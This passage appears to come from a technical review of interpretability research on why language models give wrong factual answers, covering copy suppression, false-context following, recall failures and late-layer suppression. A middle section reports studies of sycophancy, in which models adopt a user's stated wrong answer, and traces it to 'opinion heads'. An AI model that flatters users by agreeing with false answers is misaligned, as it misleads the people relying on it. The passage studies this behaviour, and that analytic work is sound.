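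Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention from the last position to the false word in these two heads. With a multiplier of 5, the share of true answers rose from 4% to about 50%. The same change to three heads in Pythia raised it from 30% to about 50%. Ablating the two GPT-2 heads reduced true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%. These interventions are good evidence that the heads influence the outcome, but they don't show that the heads recall facts.

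### Copy suppression

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already examined L10H7 on ordinary web text and found that its main role was to discourage repetition. They describe the mechanism in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends back to that word.
3. The head lowers the word's logit.

For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers may predict a second "love". Attention head L10H7 suppresses this prediction, which makes "war" more likely. To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, researchers removed everything it does except copy suppression. The reduced head preserved 76.9% of the original's effect on the model's predictions. Another head, L11H10, also suppresses copying and often compensates when L10H7 is missing.

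The copying that these heads oppose can be just as indiscriminate. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-2 XL and four Llama models gave a higher probability to any word that had appeared in the prompt. Placing the random word "Promotion" before a question about the colour of mangoes made "Promotion" a more likely answer. Such words usually started with a tiny probability, which could rise by a factor of 10 to 100. False statements had a stronger effect than true ones, so meaning affects the size of the increase but isn't needed to cause it.

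### The 2025 re-examination

If L10H7 suppresses any repeated word, it should also suppress a true one. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the original experiments, reproduced most of the results, and then tested this prediction. The table shows their results for GPT-2 small when they multiplied the two heads' attention to the false word.

| Attention multiplied by | True answers |
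|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% |
| 1 (no change) | 4.1% |
| 2 | 13.8% |
| 5 | 50.3% |
| 10 | 52.7% |
| 100 | 0.7% |

At a multiplier of 100, the model mostly produced neither word. Changing random heads in the same layers instead left the false word dominant at multipliers up to 10, so the gain depended on the selected heads. Strengthening them also increased true answers when the two sentences had different structures.

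In their main test, Campregher and colleagues replaced the false word in the prompt with the true one, so the model only had to repeat a correct statement. Heads that specifically suppress falsehoods should not have reduced accuracy here. But GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% at a multiplier of 5 and below 70% at 10. Pythia's also fell below 70% at 10, and its wrong answers were mostly "the" or "also".

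Multiplying attention by ten pushes a head well outside its normal range, so some of this decline could be general damage. But accuracy also fell steadily at smaller multipliers, and the earlier study of L10H7 found copy suppression in ordinary text without strengthening the head. So suppression of repeated words in general is a better explanation than suppression of false statements.

The re-examination also leaves it unclear how many of the recovered answers came from memory. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject contained the right answer. For example, "Apple A5" includes the name of the company that developed it. With a multiplier of 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the others. In 45% of the others, it gave neither the true word nor the false one. Once the heads had suppressed the false word, the model could often have copied the true one from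 the subject.

Pythia depended less on such hints, which appeared in only 29% of its prompts. In the remaining prompts, strengthening the heads raised the share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%. This gain is better evidence of recall, but it is much smaller than the main result for GPT-2.

### Differences between subjects, models and wordings

A head's effect can depend on the kind of answer the prompt requires. In GPT-2, Campregher and colleagues found that the main heads varied in strength between categories but always pushed in the same direction. In Pythia-6.9B, one head in layer 24 promoted the false word when the answer was a place and the true word when it was a language. Its average effect over all prompts was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it. Campregher and colleagues suggest that heads become more specialised as models grow, but the two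 models come from different families, so differences other than size could explain the result.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, had found similar specialisation in Pythia-1.4B. Their prompts made false claims about capitals, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. They identified a "memory head" that favoured the true city. When they multiplied its value vectors (the information it passes on) by −0.7, the model gave the false city in 86% of prompts, up from 26%, and the true city in 4%, down from 43%. Strengthening the head raised true answers only to 50%.

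The same intervention failed on CounterFact, a dataset covering many subjects, where it reduced both true and false answers. An analysis of the head's weights showed that the head mainly promoted geographical words. It was therefore reasonable to call it a "memory head" for questions about capitals, but not for recall in general.

Yu and colleagues also reported that larger models relied more on memory, especially for countries that appear often in training text. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, retested these findings on 31 models and six kinds of fact. Larger models generally gave more memorised answers, but the effect of a country's frequency disappeared in some models, including Qwen3-32B. The average share of memorised answers ranged from 7% for company headquarters to 58% for official languages.

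Some of the low shares reflect missing knowledge. For instance, GPT-2 and the smaller Pythia models named none of the book authors even without a false statement in the prompt, so there was no stored fact to compete with the false statement.

Wording had an even larger effect. Qwen3-14B never preferred the memorised capital when the prompt ended in a question, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. A result from one template, such as the 96% for GPT-2's "Redefine" prompts, is therefore weak evidence of how often a model follows false statements in general.

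### When the user asserts a wrong answer

Sometimes the false statement is the user's opinion. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven models multiple-choice exam questions together with a statement such as "I believe the right answer is B", where the stated answer was always wrong. The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average (range 46.6% to 95.1%). These figures include questions that the models would have answered wrongly anyway, so they overstate how often the user's opinion changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

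Claims of expertise made little difference, changing agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points in any model. Grammatical person had a larger effect, with models agreeing more with "I believe" than with "they believe", by 13.6% on average.

Wang and colleagues used the logit lens to find where Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's preference shifted to the user's answer. Runs with and without the user's opinion in the prompt looked similar in the early layers and separated around layers 16 to 19, after which the user's answer dominated. With the opinion in the prompt, the correct answer did not gain a strong lead at any layer. Layerwise overthinking would require late layers to override a correct preference that had already formed. Despite the paper's title, these readings suggest that the opinion kept such a preference from forming.

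To test for a causal effect, they patched activations between the two runs at layer 32. Inserting the activation from the run without an opinion reduced agreement by 36%, and the reverse patch raised agreement to 47%. But layer 32 is the model's last, so its output contains the combined effects of all earlier layers. The patch would probably have worked wherever the preference had formed, so it is weak evidence that sycophancy begins in the late layers.

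In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence and place the start earlier. They used only science questions that the model answered correctly on its own but got wrong after the user named a wrong option. Of the questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly on its own, 32.8% had at least one wrong option with this effect. Their control prompt contained no opinion but swapped the letters of two options, so that the correct letter really did change.

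At each layer, they copied the last position's vector from the original run into the other two runs. In the control, this patch had almost no effect before layer 17, which suggests that the model selects its answer from that layer on. In the run with an opinion, the patch began to restore the correct answer around layer 12. Information about the opinion had therefore reached the last position several layers before the logit lens showed any preference.

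A few early heads carried most of this information. Replacing the outputs of four of them with their values from the original run reduced agreement from 100% to 13.5%. The effect was more spread out in Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, where replacing ten heads reduced agreement to 18.6% and 23.0%. Zero-ablating a single head in Llama raised accuracy on prompts with an opinion by up to 44 percentage points, and no single ablation lowered accuracy on prompts without an opinion by more than 6 points.

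These "opinion heads" differ from the false induction heads that copy wrong labels from examples. None of the top ten in Llama met the usual criteria for an induction head. Eight of the ten also remained among the most important when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen "the lightest and most abundant element". Simple copying can't explain this. Chen and colleagues propose that the heads pass on a pointer to the user's preferred option, and that later heads use this pointer to retrieve the answer. Moving an opinion head's output to an unrelated question did little to make the original wrong answer more likely there, which supports their proposal.

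Seven of the top ten early heads in the instruction-tuned model were also in the base model's top ten. The strongest had more than twice the effect they had in the base model, so tuning seems to have amplified an existing mechanism.

Not all agreement with users works this way. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without proposing an answer, only four of Llama's ten most important early heads were the same. Several of the others carried information about the model's original correct answer, and Chen and colleagues infer that these heads suppress that answer. Models may also differ in how they represent sycophancy. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents agreement on facts and agreement on opinions more distinctly than Gemma-3-12B-IT does.

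### What a head's label establishes

The label "factual head" correctly describes L10H7 in one measurement, where its output favoured the true word over the false one on prompts that contained a false statement. Intervening on the head can also change the answer. Neither result shows that the head stores the fact or can tell true statements from false ones, and the head also worked against the repeated word when that word was true.

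An attention head's effect can reverse when the same falsehood is presented differently. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) identified the four heads in Gemma-2b whose removal most increased the probability of the false answer when the prompt contained a single false sentence. When they replaced that sentence with a coherent passage supporting the same falsehood, removing two of the four heads made the false answer less likely. For one of them, the change in probability went from +0.13 to −0.17.

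Researchers also can't predict from the labels what will happen when they change several heads together. With the longer passages, the true answer started with a probability of 0.03. The single most helpful intervention raised it to 0.12 and the top three together raised it to 0.24, but the top ten together raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues suggest that changing earlier components alters the input to later ones, and so changes their behavior.

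## Wrong answers to simple factual questions: where recall breaks down

Language models also get simple factual questions wrong when the prompt contains no false labels or statements to copy. Either the model never learned the fact or it failed to recall it. Under the three-step account of correct recall, early MLPs may not add the right attribute to the subject's vector, or later attention heads may extract the wrong attribute from it.

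### Sorting errors by where the true answer appears

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that found the "memory head" for capitals, tried to distinguish these two failures in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They took about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank prompts from ParaRel, a dataset that words each fact in several ways, and kept only relations with a single right answer. For example, "The headquarter of Strait Shipping is located in" should continue with "Wellington". They tested Llama-2-7B-chat, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and counted the most probable capitalised token as each model's answer.

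They sorted each wrong answer as follows:

1. Take the MLP output at the last token of the subject, in every layer.
2. Apply the logit lens to each of these outputs and rank the whole vocabulary by score.
3. Find the best rank that the true answer reaches in any layer.
4. If that rank is within the top 1% of the vocabulary, call the error an answer extraction error. Otherwise, call it a knowledge enrichment error.

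In an extraction error, the MLPs supposedly retrieved the right answer but attention failed to select it. In an enrichment error, the MLPs never retrieved it.

| Model | Accuracy | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more enrichment errors because it has less general knowledge. But Pythia answered slightly fewer prompts correctly than GPT-J, and enrichment errors made up less than half as large a share of its mistakes. The logit lens works better on some models than on others, which may account for some of the difference.

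The 1% threshold is also lenient. In Llama-2 it admits 320 tokens in each of 32 layers, so up to 10,240 different tokens, almost a third of the vocabulary, could pass for one subject. The real number must be smaller because the lists overlap, but a common answer such as "English" or "London" might still pass for many subjects whether or not the model knows the fact. To rule this out, we would need to know how often wrong answers of the same type pass.

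The attention measurements further complicate the distinction between the two types of error, because in both, attention at the last position failed to favour the true answer over the subject's other attributes. Yu and colleagues explain that heads can't select an attribute that the MLPs never supplied. If so, extraction fails in every error, and the rule only determines whether enrichment seems to have failed as well.

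Some of the answers that the paper counts as errors may not be wrong. Its main illustration of an extraction error is the prompt "Vladimir Nabokov was born in", which Llama-2 completed with "Russia". The dataset gives the true answer as Germany, but Nabokov was born in St Petersburg. In another example, the model continued "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April" instead of "Ukraine", but "April" is also a reasonable way to finish the sentence. Both examples come from a list of six drawn at random, so such problems are probably not rare.

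### Adding noise and restoring one value

To test whether the suspected components cause the errors, Yu and colleagues used a variant of activation patching. They measured the model's preference for the wrong answer as

y = log [ p(wrong answer) / p(true answer) ]

which is positive when the model prefers the wrong answer. The test has three runs:

1. Run the original prompt, save the internal values and compute y.
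2. Add random noise to the subject's token vectors, run the model again and compute the new preference, y′. Keep only noise samples that move the model towards the true answer.
3. Run the noised prompt again with one internal value swapped, and compute y″.

The paper describes the direction of the swap inconsistently. In the instructions for the third run, the value from the original run goes into the noised run. If that value causes the error, the preference for the wrong answer should return. But in the explanation that follows, a value from the noised run replaces the original one and makes the model more accurate. The first version tests whether the value is sufficient for the error, and the second tests whether it is necessary.

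The formula for the effect, y″ − y, doesn't settle the matter. If y is 5, y′ is 0.5 and y″ is 2, the swapped value restores 1.5 points of preference for the wrong answer compared with the noised run, but the formula gives −3. Yet Yu and colleagues describe the effect as a decrease in hallucination and plot it on a positive scale.

The noised runs also didn't reliably favor the true answer. The researchers write in the main text that they kept only noise that made the true answer more likely than the wrong one. But in the appendix, they report that this noise lowered y from 11.7 to 2.3 on average, which still leaves the wrong answer about ten times as likely as the true one. Noise on a subject's name removes information about the subject, so it could weaken the wrong answer without helping the model recall the right one.

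With these reservations, the results match the proposed division. Lower-layer MLPs had the largest effects in enrichment errors, and upper-layer attention had the largest in extraction errors. The average effects were all below 2, small compared with the 9.4 points that the noise removed. Yu and colleagues had sorted the errors without using the noise test, so the different patterns are some evidence that the two groups differ. But the researchers report effects only for MLPs at the subject and attention at the last position, so the results can't show whether other components, such as MLPs at the last position, also contributed to the errors.

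### Other signs of the two types, and a repair

Yu and colleagues also looked for what they call external signs of the two types, though these all come from the model's own vectors or probabilities. The table gives averages over the three models. Association is the inner product of the input vectors for the subject and the answer.

| Measure | Enrichment errors | Extraction errors |
|---|---|---|
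| Association of subject with true answer | 0.47 | 1.17 |
| Association of subject with wrong answer | 0.81 | 1.69 |
| Noise samples that failed to make the model prefer the true answer | 86% | 45% |
| Uncertainty (entropy of the prediction) | 4.54 | 4.76 |

In extraction errors, the subject is strongly associated with both answers, and noise more easily shifts the model towards the true one. This fits the idea that the model could have retrieved the right answer. The paper also states that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but its entropy figures suggest they are slightly more certain.

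The researchers then tried to repair recall by fine-tuning each model on questions it had answered wrongly. They added two terms to the ordinary training objective. One rewards MLP outputs that favour the true answer under the logit lens, and the other rewards attention outputs that favour the true answer over the wrong one. The next table shows results on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on reworded training questions, followed by the percentage of previously correct answers that stayed correct.

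| Method | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 27.5 / 91.7 | 22.6 / 98.5 | 13.8 / 74.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 41.8 / 82.3 | 37.9 / 89.9 | 34.4 / 86.0 |
| MEND, which edits stored facts | 39.8 / 86.9 | 34.3 / 91.8 | 36.7 / 89.2 |
| DoLa, which contrasts late and early layers | 27.0 / 69.6 | 23.8 / 66.5 | 16.8 / 71.7 |
| Fine-tuning with the two added terms | 47.6 / 95.5 | 46.9 / 92.4 | 43.8 / 89.4 |

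Ordinary fine-tuning is the fairest baseline, because DoLa and the five-example prompt don't give the model the answers to the test questions. The added terms improve on it by 6 to 9 points here and by 4 to 11 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

This is a useful gain, but it doesn't confirm the diagnosis. The training data included the right answer to every question that was later reworded for the test, so the model may have learned new facts instead of getting better at recalling old ones. The added terms also acted on both attention and MLPs in layers 20 to 25 of models with 28 or 32 layers, whereas the noise test had implicated MLPs in the lower layers.

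### The same fact asked in two ways

Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, studied only facts that the model could produce, which made missing knowledge a less likely cause of its errors. They wrote more than 30,000 prompts, with several wordings for each type of fact in CounterFact, and selected facts that Llama-2-7B-chat got right in one wording and wrong in another. For example, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with "mathematics", but given "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is", it replied that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information".

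They then used the logit lens to track the correct token's rank through the layers at the last position. For each type of fact, they found the layer where the correct token most often ranked first. Averaged over all types, it ranked first there 78% of the time when the model answered correctly and 31% when it answered wrongly. The corresponding figures for ranking in the top five were 93% and 57%.

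Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of these errors were failures of recall, in which the right answer never became the leading candidate. In a minority, the right answer led in the middle layers, but later layers suppressed it. The next section examines this second pattern, called layerwise overthinking.

The 31% is a minimum because different prompts can peak at different layers, so the right answer may have ranked first at some layer in more of the failures. Even at the best layer, the lens also failed to rank the right answer first in 22% of successful runs. Some of the apparent failures of recall may therefore be failures of the lens.

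Correct answers usually emerged around layer 20 of 32, while wrong outputs became visible under the logit lens only in the last two layers. The tuned lens often showed wrong outputs much earlier. Jiang and colleagues interpret these early signs as guesses that the model forms before it has finished processing the question.

This study uses "wrong" broadly. In a manual check of about 200 failures, only around half of the answers named an incorrect entity. The rest expressed uncertainty or contained irrelevant text, as in the Barrow example.

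### Why the two studies blame different components

For Llama-2-7B-chat, Yu and colleagues attribute most errors to attention, whereas Jiang and colleagues conclude that MLPs matter more. Jiang's team projected each component's output into the vocabulary and found that attention and MLPs contributed about equally to successful recall around layer 20. When recall failed, MLPs near the end of the network lowered the score of the right answer and raised that of the wrong one. The team also used zero ablation on about 200 pairs of prompts.

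Much of the disagreement comes from the two teams studying MLPs in different places, where they have different functions. The first team studied MLPs at the subject's position, where enrichment should happen. The second team's main evidence concerns MLPs at the last position, late in the network, which the first team's noise test left out.

The teams also set different standards for recall. Suppose a model answers "Toronto" to a question about Canada's capital. "Ottawa" reaches rank 200 in one MLP output at the word "Canada" but never ranks higher than third at the last position. Under the 1% rule, this is an extraction error because the MLPs retrieved the answer, but by the second team's measure it is failed recall because the answer never ranked first. The 77.9% and 31% figures are therefore compatible.

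The late MLPs may produce a guess after recall has failed, rather than cause the failure. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (Saynova, Hagström and colleagues, 2024) provides some support for this. It separates predictions that reflect memorised facts from guesses and from rules of thumb, such as assuming that someone with a Swedish-sounding name was born in Sweden. In GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, memorised facts depended on middle-layer MLPs, while guesses and rules of thumb depended on late MLPs at the last position.

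A model may also answer correctly without knowing the fact. Saynova and colleagues examined 1,209 CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly. They judged that the model probably relied on rules of thumb for 510 of them, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for it to have memorised. Some of the "known" facts in the two-wordings study may likewise have been lucky guesses under one wording.

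Later studies haven't settled the relative importance of the two components. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) reports that in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a band of middle-layer MLPs is most active at factual tokens, and less active when those tokens are hallucinated. This is consistent with MLPs failing to retrieve facts, but it is only a correlation. *From Architecture to Output* (2026) compared models with and without attention, trained on the same data, and found no difference in how often they failed on rare facts. But both kinds of model got nearly all of these questions wrong, so the comparison can't rule out a role for attention.

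### Detecting an error without explaining it

Jiang and colleagues used the difference between correct and incorrect outputs to build an error detector that works without being given the right answer. For each answer, they recorded the probability of its first token at every layer under both lenses. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on these probabilities. It correctly classified 88% of Llama-2-7B-chat's test answers and 82–88% of those from three other models.

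A detector can succeed by using any difference between right and wrong answers, even one that doesn't cause the errors. Many of the failures here began with a word such as "not", whose probability may develop differently from that of a name or a profession. The researchers also split the curves at random, so the same wordings could appear in both training and test data. If some wordings fail more often and leave a distinctive trace in the curves, the classifier could learn to recognise those wordings. To show that a curve's shape reflects the cause of an error, researchers would have to change what produces that shape and see whether the answer changes.

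Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, show what such detectors may pick up instead of truth. They blocked attention to the subject and measured how far the model's predictions shifted. They called a wrong answer an associated hallucination if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers, meaning that the answer relied on what the model had learned about the subject, such as completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". They called all other wrong answers unassociated.

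In Llama-3-8B, associated hallucinations followed nearly the same internal path as correct answers. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best score for separating hallucinations from correct answers was 0.93 for unassociated hallucinations and 0.69 for associated ones. The detectors seem to measure whether the model is using knowledge about the subject, which often accompanies a right answer but doesn't guarantee one.

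Training the model to refuse had a similar limit. After training on unassociated hallucinations, Llama refused 82% of new cases of that type, but after training on associated ones, it refused only 33%.

These two categories resemble enrichment and extraction errors, but the proportions are very different. About 84% of Llama-3-8B's errors were unassociated, which suggests that the model retrieved little about the subject. Under the 1% rule, only 22% of Llama-2's errors counted as failed enrichment. The models, questions and classification rules all differ. Cheang and colleagues also chose a strict threshold, the average for correct answers, which some correct answers must fall below. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how often each kind of failure occurs.

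### A famous name in place of an obscure one

In some associated hallucinations, a famous name displaces a rarer one. In *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025), a prompt describes Elon Ganor, a technology entrepreneur and photo artist, but the model gives "Elon Musk" a much higher probability than "Elon Ganor". The researchers propose that descriptions such as "technology entrepreneur" activate associations with the more famous name, which shift the residual stream away from the right answer across the layers.

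Their method, which shares its name with the paper, draws a map of related words at each layer. It applies the logit lens at the answer position and keeps the highest-scoring words. To link two words, it replaces the prompt token that best supports the first word and measures how far the final probability of the second word falls. The researchers then compute a contextual alignment score:

score = alignment with words that fit the context / alignment with all the selected words

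A falling score means the vector is moving towards a competing interpretation. In another example, a prompt mentions a river bank. The words at layer 15 still relate to rivers, but at layers 23 and 27 they mostly relate to money, and the model answers as if the prompt meant a financial bank.

Bhatia and colleagues report a correlation of −0.863 between the final-layer score and the hallucination rate. The model computes its output directly from the final layer's vector, so a strong correlation there is unsurprising. If a score from an earlier layer predicted errors equally well, that would be better evidence that drift precedes the errors.

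The interventions change words in the prompt, not components of the network, so they can't show which heads or MLPs cause the drift. The researchers write that the method is "not a mechanistic decomposition". They tested only models with 135 million to about 1 billion parameters, mainly on ambiguous prompts. Models this small may never have learned about Ganor, in which case Musk's name didn't displace a correct memory.

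### Right in a short answer, wrong in a long one

A fact can also be harder to recall when it is part of a longer answer. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, wrote five factual questions on each of 600 topics. They tested 16 models, ranging from 1 to 12 billion parameters, by asking each question separately and then all five in one request. Nearly all the models were more accurate when they answered the questions separately. The two answers were both right or both wrong for 73–78% of facts, and more often both wrong.

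In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first requested fact to 30% for the fifth. The researchers attribute this to the growing burden of handling several requests at once. The later questions may also have been harder, but accuracy in long answers alone can't show whether they were.

Correct and wrong facts also came in runs. After four correct facts in a row, the next was correct 57% of the time, but after three wrong ones, it was correct only 24% of the time. An early mistake may lead to later ones, but a model that knows a topic well would produce runs of correct answers anyway.

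Obaid ul Islam and colleagues compared the internal processes by zero-ablating each attention head and MLP layer in four small Qwen models. For each answer token, they selected the most important components until these accounted for 90% of the token's logit. They did this for 120 facts that the models got right in both formats and 120 that the models got right in only one. The overlap between the sets of components for the two formats, measured as the number shared divided by the number in either set, was 0.316 for the consistent facts and 0.272 for the others. A classifier that used six such measures predicted which group a fact belonged to with 76% accuracy according to the paper's body, or 78% according to its abstract.

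The difference in overlap is small, and it could result from the inconsistency rather than cause it. A model that answers correctly in one format and incorrectly in the other produces different tokens, which may depend on different components. A stronger test would copy internal values from the short answer into the long one and check whether the model then states the right fact.

### Recall failures in newer models

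Failed recall remains common in much larger models. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The study counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the passage that originally preceded it. It counted the fact as known if the model also answered four questions about it, two of which reversed the direction of the fact.

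GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. In models built for written reasoning, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that the model had encoded but could not directly recall. Rare facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and directly recalled 63% of those it had encoded. For the most-visited pages, it had encoded 99.5% and directly recalled 85% of those.

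The definitions widen the gap between encoding and recall, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. The original passage may also help the model guess. Even so, the results suggest that missing knowledge explains fewer errors in the strongest models than in small ones. Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of the same facts.

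Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of wording across 104 statistical tests. This doesn't necessarily contradict the two-wordings study, because Jiang and colleagues deliberately selected facts for which wording changed the answer. Their results show what happens inside a model in those cases, not how common the cases are.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, narrowed down when recall fails as a model generates an answer. They gave the model only the first token of the correct answer and let it continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on English questions with multi-token answers. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model, so the benefit depended on which token they supplied.

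The first token gives away part of the answer, so a corrected answer doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. However, the models solved most of the corrected questions on their own when they could reason first. They also continued a correct first token more confidently than an equally likely incorrect one of the same type, which suggests that they partly recognised the right answer. But accuracy barely improved when Sok and colleagues had the models try different first characters without being given the correct one, because the models still preferred their own wrong beginning.

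## Late layers that weaken or replace a correct prediction

Late layers can work against a correct prediction by lowering the probability of the right answer or by putting a different token ahead of it. Researchers often call both effects suppression, but only the second changes the answer of a model that always outputs its most probable token. If the late layers cut the probability of "Ottawa" from 60% to 30%, and no other token rises above 10%, such a model still answers "Ottawa". A model that samples tokens in proportion to their probabilities, as chatbots often do, would give that answer half as often.

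Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick tracked the rank of the correct answer and reported that it stayed first through the final layers. Lv and colleagues later tracked its probability on similar prompts and found that it fell sharply at the end. Both results can be true because an answer can lose most of its probability and still rank first, so measuring only rank can miss a weakened prediction.

### Lower confidence in the final layer

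Lv and colleagues gave GPT-2 small 225 prompts, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", by combining 15 wordings with 15 countries. They measured the probability of the correct capital before and after each part of the last layer. Both the attention heads and the MLP reduced it.

Most heads in that layer attended mainly to the first token of the prompt, which usually means that nothing in the prompt was relevant to the head's function. These heads still add to the residual stream, and some promoted frequent tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. Blocking any one head didn't remove the effect, so many heads probably contribute to it.

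To study the MLP, the researchers approximated its output by linear regression:

MLP output ≈ b + weighted sum of the layer's head outputs + w · (residual stream entering the layer)

The vector b is the part that stays the same across prompts. In GPT-2 small, it pointed in nearly the same direction as the average of the token vectors in the output matrix, weighted by each token's frequency in training text (cosine similarity 0.933, where 1 means the same direction). Adding b therefore moves the prediction towards what the model might predict from word frequency alone.

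Training could reward this lower confidence. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that came next. Suppose the capital comes next in 60% of training texts and something else, such as "not" or "home", in the other 40%. If we treat all the alternatives as one, a model that gives the capital 99% has an average loss of 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 4.61 = 1.85, while a model that gives it 60% has a loss of 0.67. Both rank the capital first, but training favours the less confident model. This explains why the final output should be less confident, but not why the last layer should lower the confidence, since earlier layers could have produced the lower probability directly.

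Lv and colleagues tried two countermeasures. Making the last layer's heads attend only to the final position raised the capital's probability after the attention step from 13.4% to 31.7%. Subtracting b from the residual stream raised the final probability from 15.5% to 25.9%. They also report an overall rise from 5.5% to 25.9%, apparently from using both together.

These interventions are good evidence that the two components lower the capital's probability in GPT-2 small. The evidence for the "average token" account is weaker, and Lv and colleagues call their hypothesis about the final MLP "anecdotal" because they could test it only in the GPT-2 family. They projected b onto the plane containing the right answer and the average token, then compared it with the direction from the right answer to the average token. Even within the GPT-2 family, the similarity varied from relatively small in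 GPT-2 small to 0.661 in GPT-2 large and 0.976 in GPT-2 medium. A random direction in the plane would reach at least 0.661 about 27% of the time.

Lv and colleagues describe the mechanism as universal, but the role of attention varies by model. In Llama-2-7B, the last layer's attention heads promoted the correct answer, and only the MLP suppressed it. The chat version of that model assigned the capital an average probability of 77%, compared with 29% for the base version. The researchers suggest that training on human preferences may have weakened the mechanism, since people prefer the name of the capital to a safe word like "not".

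This is mainly evidence of lower confidence, because the paper reports average probabilities, not how often another token became more probable than the capital. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-2 small tended to continue with words such as "not", but a sentence that begins "The capital of France is not" can still be true.

### Does a different answer win?

There is less evidence that late layers replace a right answer with a wrong one. In the study that used two wordings to ask for each fact, the right token had ranked first at a middle layer in 31% of failures. Late replacement therefore seems to happen, but it does not seem to be the usual reason for failed recall.

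*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports a possible case of late layers weakening a correct prediction when models miscount the letters in a word. Classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors could recover the right count, but the logit lens showed later layers increasingly favouring wrong counts. The final MLP accounted for almost all of the effect and removed about 7.5% of the right answer's probability. A loss of that size changes the answer only if the right and wrong counts already had similar probabilities. The classifiers' success also doesn't show that the right count was ever the model's top prediction. Sok and colleagues found that whether researchers can decode an answer from a middle layer is a separate matter from whether the model finally selects it.

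Other errors involve no late change. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 sound clips for which a model answered correctly when given the audio but wrongly when given its own written caption. With the caption, the wrong concept typically took over at about the depth where correct answers first emerge, and the model never revised it.

### Forcing a right and a wrong completion

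In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) compared correct and incorrect answers layer by layer, without waiting for the model to make a mistake. He wrote 300 questions on finance, medicine and transport, each with one correct and one incorrect single-token answer. One asks whether a retired 68-year-old client should choose high-yield bonds at 8% or treasury bonds at 4%. In 182 questions, a superficial cue, such as the higher return, favours the wrong answer.

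Each model processed every question three times: with the correct token appended, with the incorrect token appended, and with nothing appended. Marín subtracted the vector for the bare question from the vectors for the two answers, which left the change that each answer had caused. In six models with 1 to 13 billion parameters, the two changes had almost equal average lengths at every depth measured, never differing by more than 5.5%. But they pointed in increasingly different directions, with their cosine similarity falling from 1.00 at the start to 0.65–0.80 in the middle layers. (A seventh model, Qwen2 1.5B, split some answers into several tokens, which probably spoiled its results.)

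He also used the logit lens at the appended token to compute

κ = p(correct token) / (p(correct token) + p(incorrect token))

With the incorrect token appended, κ fell as low as 0.08 in the late layers of LLaMA-2 13B and Mistral 7B. At 0.08, the lens gave the incorrect token about 11.5 times the probability of the correct one. With the correct token appended, κ ended between 0.72 and 0.93.

In both runs, the ratio favours whichever token Marín had appended, so the result doesn't show that the models reject wrong answers, despite the paper's title. He acknowledges that the model may be conforming to the appended token, and proposes a third run with an unrelated token to distinguish conformity from rejection. The position where he took the reading makes conformity more plausible, because a transformer's output at any position predicts the *next* token. κ therefore compares the two words as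 continuations after an answer, not as answers. A general tendency to repeat words from the prompt could produce the same result.

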